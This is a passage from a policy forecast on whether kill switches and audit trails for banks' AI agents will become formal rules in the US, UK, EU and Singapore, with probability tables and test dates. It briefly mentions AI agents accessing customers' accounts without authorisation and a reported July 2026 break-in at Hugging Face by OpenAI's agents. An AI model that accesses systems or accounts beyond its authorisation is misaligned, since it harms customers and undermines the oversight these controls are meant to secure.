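Even if Congress adopted all of these demands, a bank would not be required to have a kill switch or keep an agent's logs. The attorneys general are mainly concerned with the companies that develop AI. The demand for public findings comes closest to affecting a bank, because investigators can't establish what an agent did without records.

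British parliamentarians have also focused mostly on other measures. The Treasury Committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. It also wanted the finance ministry to designate major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them under the financial authorities' direct oversight. The committee criticised the ministry for not committing to that date, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Designation could help a bank that depends on a provider's model, but the bank would still have to build its own kill switch.

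In December, two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Maxine Waters and Brittany Pettersen, wrote to the Financial Stability Oversight Council before its meeting on the 10th. The council brings together the main US financial regulators. House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congresswoman Brittany Pettersen Urge Immediate FSOC Action* (2026) quotes their complaint that regulators have offered "remarkably little public analysis or regulations" on the risks of agents. Waters and Pettersen asked for a plan to improve supervision and regulation. Their concerns include crashes caused by fast-moving agents and agents that enter customers' accounts without authorisation.

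The better argument for a rule on kill switches is that a common minimum would stop firms from undercutting rivals that spend money on controls. Suppose two banks offer the same service, and one spends £400,000 a year on a tested kill switch, staff cover at night and fallback software. The other spends nothing on these and can charge less until something goes wrong. A rule would also help a small firm whose vendor won't change a standard contract, because the vendor would have to offer the controls to every client the rule covers.

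A rule would also protect the customers of firms that no examiner visits, such as a retailer whose agent issues refunds.

Opponents of a rule can reply that firms may comply on paper and remain unsafe, as Knight Capital did before its trading losses. An untested button would satisfy a duty to "have a kill switch". That is a good reason for the rule to require testing, as the EU's trading standard does, but it doesn't show that a rule would be useless. A harder objection is that firms may do no more than the rule requires. If the law demanded one test a year, a bank with a payments agent that changes every week might cut its monthly tests to one a year.

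### Why authorities prefer principles

The authorities avoid detailed rules mainly because the technology changes faster than they can write them. In April, the US agencies gave this reason for not covering AI agents. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that banks must still address the risks even though the agencies avoided the subject.

A numerical rule can become outdated as agents get faster. Suppose a rule gives firms five minutes to stop an agent. If the agent makes 30 wrong payments an hour, each worth £2,000, five minutes of errors costs £5,000. If a later agent works 100 times as fast, a firm could lose £500,000 in the same five minutes and still comply with the rule.

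The problem is much smaller for a rule that sets an outcome than for a detailed one. A regulator could require each firm to set a maximum loss for every agent and prove once a year that it can stop the agent before its losses reach that limit. A faster agent would need a faster stop, without any change in the law. The EU's trading standard has lasted in a similar way, because it covers trading agents without mentioning AI.

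Banks also like the present arrangements. JPMorganChase favours proportionate practices, and UK Finance has complained about expectations of human involvement. According to Breeden's April letter, firms that met the Bank late in 2025 supported its framework for AI but thought risk management would need to evolve as AI becomes more complex. The letter also reports that many respondents to a 2022 discussion paper saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely.

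This evidence is limited because the 2022 paper came out before most firms had considered using agents, and because firms asked about barriers to adoption will naturally discuss rules they find too strict rather than missing rules. A formal rule could also be proportionate. A regulator could require a kill switch only for agents that can move money, change customers' records or lock accounts, and exempt agents that only assist with research.

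In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners already have many of the tools they need to make sure that banks' AI operates safely. Examiners can ask for a test record without a new law, but the recent federal limits on supervisory criticism that Law360 reports may make it hard for them to act on what they find.

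The people in charge are also unlikely to switch to binding rules without a strong reason, because they have just chosen guidance in two places. In May, Michelle Bowman asked whether the Federal Reserve's guidance is fit for the future, which leaves room for change but doesn't commit the Fed to a rule. Bailey, who runs the Bank of England, also chairs the FSB, whose final practices in October were voluntary.

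### What could change their minds

A serious loss caused by a bank's own agent would be the strongest reason to turn the expectations into formal rules, though the pressure to do so would depend on who lost the money. If an agent sent £250,000 to the wrong suppliers, the bank would probably bear the loss and face difficult questions at its next examination. But politicians would immediately demand a rule if an agent emptied 10,000 customers' savings accounts.

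Even after a serious loss, a binding rule might take years. The SEC could adopt its market access rule six months after the flash crash because it had proposed the rule four months before the crash. No US or UK authority appears to have published a draft rule on stopping AI agents used outside trading, so regulators would probably respond to a serious loss in 2027 with urgent guidance and a round of examinations first, and a binding rule later, if at all.

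The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has strengthened the case for regulating developers, and the attorneys general cite it in their letter. It has done less to strengthen the case for rules on deployers, because no bank was running those agents. If a similar incident involved an agent that a bank had deployed, financial supervisors would find it much harder to leave the response to others.

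In January 2027 Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Waters is the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees financial regulators and would normally become its chair, with the power to call hearings and demand documents. The regulators would then have to explain in public why they have not issued the request for information. A new law is much less likely until at least January 2029, because the president can veto a bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

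The administration's policy suggests that new rules are less likely. In its November framework, the OCC cites a presidential order, supports the reasonable adoption of AI and suggests that AI tools can reduce "undue burdens" on the institutions it supervises. Waters and Pettersen accuse the administration of weakening bank oversight and of steering the Council away from treating AI as a risk to financial stability. They are political opponents of the administration, but the higher bar for supervisory criticism is consistent with their claim that oversight has weakened.

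Congress could also leave banks with fewer formal duties than they would have if it did nothing. A federal law that overrode state AI laws might remove state requirements without replacing them, which is why the attorneys general want Congress to rule this out.

Courts and insurers could act before any legislature. According to a Gallagher Re and MIT report cited by American Banker, US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. The percentage is so large partly because there were few such cases in 2021. An insurer could refuse to cover a payments agent unless the bank tests its kill switch every year. The bank would then be bound by contract to run the test, whatever its supervisor decided.

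### The most likely position at the end of 2028

The table gives the most likely status of each control for agents outside trading. "Enforceable guidance" means a published expectation that a supervisor can enforce through an existing general duty. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely the control is to have at least that status by the end of 2028.

| Where | Stopping an agent | Recording what it did |
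|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk agents | Formal rule: 85% | Formal rule: 85% |
| EU, banks' other agents | Enforceable guidance: 50% | Enforceable guidance: 50% |
| UK | Enforceable guidance: 70% | Enforceable guidance: 70% |
| US, federal | Examination question: almost certain | Examination question: 90% |
| US, states | Examination question: 90% | Examination question: 90% |
| Singapore | Enforceable guidance: 75% | Enforceable guidance: 75% |

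Some of these expectations are clearly binding already, or will be from a fixed date. The EU and the UK have formal rules on stopping trading agents and recording their activity, and US brokers must check and record an agent's orders like any others. General duties, such as those under the UK's senior managers regime, also apply to agents now.

The EU's AI Act will require kill switches and audit trails for high-risk agents, such as those that score individuals for loans, from December 2027. The law is already in force, so the duties will begin without a further decision by the authorities. The main risk is another last-minute delay like the one in July 2026. The duties would still be in place by the end of 2028 after a delay of a few months, which is why the estimate is as high as 85%.

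The UK is likely to turn its expectations into enforceable guidance, because the Bank has already announced some of the work. According to the April letter, the Bank intends to build on its model risk principles in 2026, using examples of good practice from supervision, and AI is among its supervisory priorities for the year. The current principles don't address agents, but after Breeden's speech the next version probably will. The guidance could be delayed or stay very general, which accounts for most of the remaining 30%.

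A formal UK rule requiring banks to have a kill switch for agents used outside trading is much less likely, perhaps 10%. Bailey does not want to start with formal regulation, the FCA is relying on its existing duties, and the Treasury Committee has not asked for such a rule.

Singapore's financial regulator has already consulted on its guidelines and doesn't need legislative approval to issue them. The main uncertainty is how specific the final text will be on each control. For example, the regulator could ask for adequate human oversight without asking for a tested kill switch.

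The expectations have about an even chance of becoming formal rules for EU banks' use of agents that are not high-risk. The European Banking Authority is already pressing for closer oversight of AI. But European supervisors have concentrated on cyberattacks, and they may prefer to see how the AI Act works before adding guidance of their own.

**In the US, the expectations will most likely remain questions that examiners ask.** Examiners have asked about kill switches since at least June, and the OCC's framework gives them a reason to continue. The chance of joint federal guidance on agents by the end of 2028 is about 40%, because the agencies still have to issue the request for information and complete the steps that follow. Even if they do issue guidance, their current policy is not to criticise banks solely for departing from it.

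The chance of a formal federal rule requiring banks to have a kill switch for their agents is about 3%. Either the president would have to sign a law requiring one, or regulators would have to reverse their current policy and complete the rulemaking within two years. A rule on agents' records is slightly more likely, at about 7%, because regulators could add it to a broader rule on payments or record-keeping.

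State examiners already have the published questions that Pape describes. A state could go further, and New York has at least talked about exploring a kill switch. But a state rule on how banks run agents may not fully apply to national banks, which federal law partly shields from state requirements. There is about a 15% chance that at least one state adopts a binding rule on kill switches or audit trails for banks' agents.

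A bank that operates in several of these places should probably build its agents to meet the strictest expectations. If its London branch needs a tested kill switch and its New York branch only has to answer questions about one, running two versions of the same agent would usually cost more than giving both branches the switch.

### Logging will probably come first

Audit trails are more likely than kill switches to become a formal rule first, even though supervisors ask about kill switches much more. In the AI Act, both duties start on the same day, but if the next formal rule for agents outside trading covers only one of the two controls, there is about a 70% chance that it will be logging.

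Rules on records would be easier to write than rules on shutdown, because legislators already know how to write them. Records of payments, trades and loans all have retention periods, and a regulator could extend these rules to an agent's instructions and approvals. It would have to specify which fields to record, how long to keep them and how to protect them from changes. A rule on shutdown would have to define when an agent has stopped, what happens to work already under way and which fallback is acceptable.

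A logging rule is also less likely to cause harm than a shutdown rule. Unneeded records waste some storage and create a privacy risk, but a rule that makes a bank shut down a payment agent too readily could keep customers from receiving their wages. Some members of the AI Consortium raised this risk in February.

The expectations are most likely to become formal rules through the regulation of payments that customers' own agents make. The UK Treasury intends to consult on how payments regulation should adapt to these payments, according to a footnote in Breeden's speech. Breeden named three issues: how a customer securely authorises an agent, especially for several purchases; how to settle disputes and decide who bears the loss from a wrong or fraudulent payment; and how authorities can avoid a patchwork of closed systems as AI firms and payment systems develop their own protocols.

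Authorisation and liability both depend on records. When an agent pays $600 for a $60 phone bill, a rule that assigns the loss has to specify what counts as proof of the $60 limit. The rule could naturally require the payment firm or the agent's provider to keep that proof. There is about a 35% chance that the UK will have a binding rule of this kind by the end of 2028. Such a rule would apply to customers' agents first and might not cover a bank's invoice agent.

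US politicians are starting to take up the same subject. Waters and Pettersen begin their case with reports of unauthorised AI access to customers' accounts, which had led large institutions to block outside agents. A regulator who wants to know whether a bank blocked the right agent will need a log.

A dramatic failure could reverse the order. If millions of people watched a bank fail to stop an agent for several hours, legislators would want a shutdown rule, and few would begin with retention periods. This possibility accounts for most of the 30%. In guidance and examinations, shutdown is already ahead and will probably stay there. An examiner can ask "who can turn this off?" without technical preparation, while checking an audit trail takes days.

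### Dates that will test the forecast

| Date | Event | What would raise the chance of formal rules | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2026 | The Financial Stability Oversight Council meets | The Council gives its AI working group the task of examining agents | The Council does not take up agents |
| 22 December 2026 | Waters and Pettersen's deadline for written answers from the Council and its member agencies | An agency gives a date for new guidance or a rule | The agencies do not answer, or point only to existing frameworks |
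| 31 December 2026 | The Treasury Committee's deadline for designating major AI and cloud providers | The finance ministry designates at least one AI provider | The deadline passes without a designation |
| January 2027 | The new US Congress meets | Committees hold hearings on banks' agents and members of both parties support a bill | Congress debates mainly whether to override state laws |
| 30 June 2027 | A reasonable limit for the US request for information | The agencies have issued it, with questions about stopping agents and keeping their records | The agencies have still not issued it |
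| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to uses such as credit scoring | Authorities start checking stop buttons and logs | EU lawmakers delay the rules again |
| 31 December 2027 | A reasonable limit for the UK Treasury's consultation on agents' payments | The Treasury proposes a duty to keep proof of a customer's authority | The Treasury relies on industry standards |

Silence past 30 June or 31 December 2027 would be a reason to revise the forecasts, though neither date is an official deadline. If the US agencies have not issued their request by the end of June, the chance of joint guidance by the end of 2028 should fall from 40% to about 15%, because too little time would remain for the later steps.

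The agencies have no legal duty to answer the December letter from two minority members by 22 December, so a late reply would reveal little about their plans. Their answers to the same questions in 2027, when Democrats control the committee, would be better evidence.

The most direct test of the claim about the EU will be whether the AI Act's high-risk rules start on time. If lawmakers delay them a second time, the 85% estimate will have been too high, and firms will have reason to doubt the next date too. If the rules start on time, banks will have to show that they can stop their credit agents, and supervisors will be able to compare those controls with whatever the same banks use for payments.

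A large loss to customers in the US caused by a bank's agent could substantially change several estimates. If it happened before the end of 2027, the chance of a formal federal rule on kill switches by the end of 2028 might rise from 3% to 15%. The chance would still be low because the agencies would be starting without a draft.
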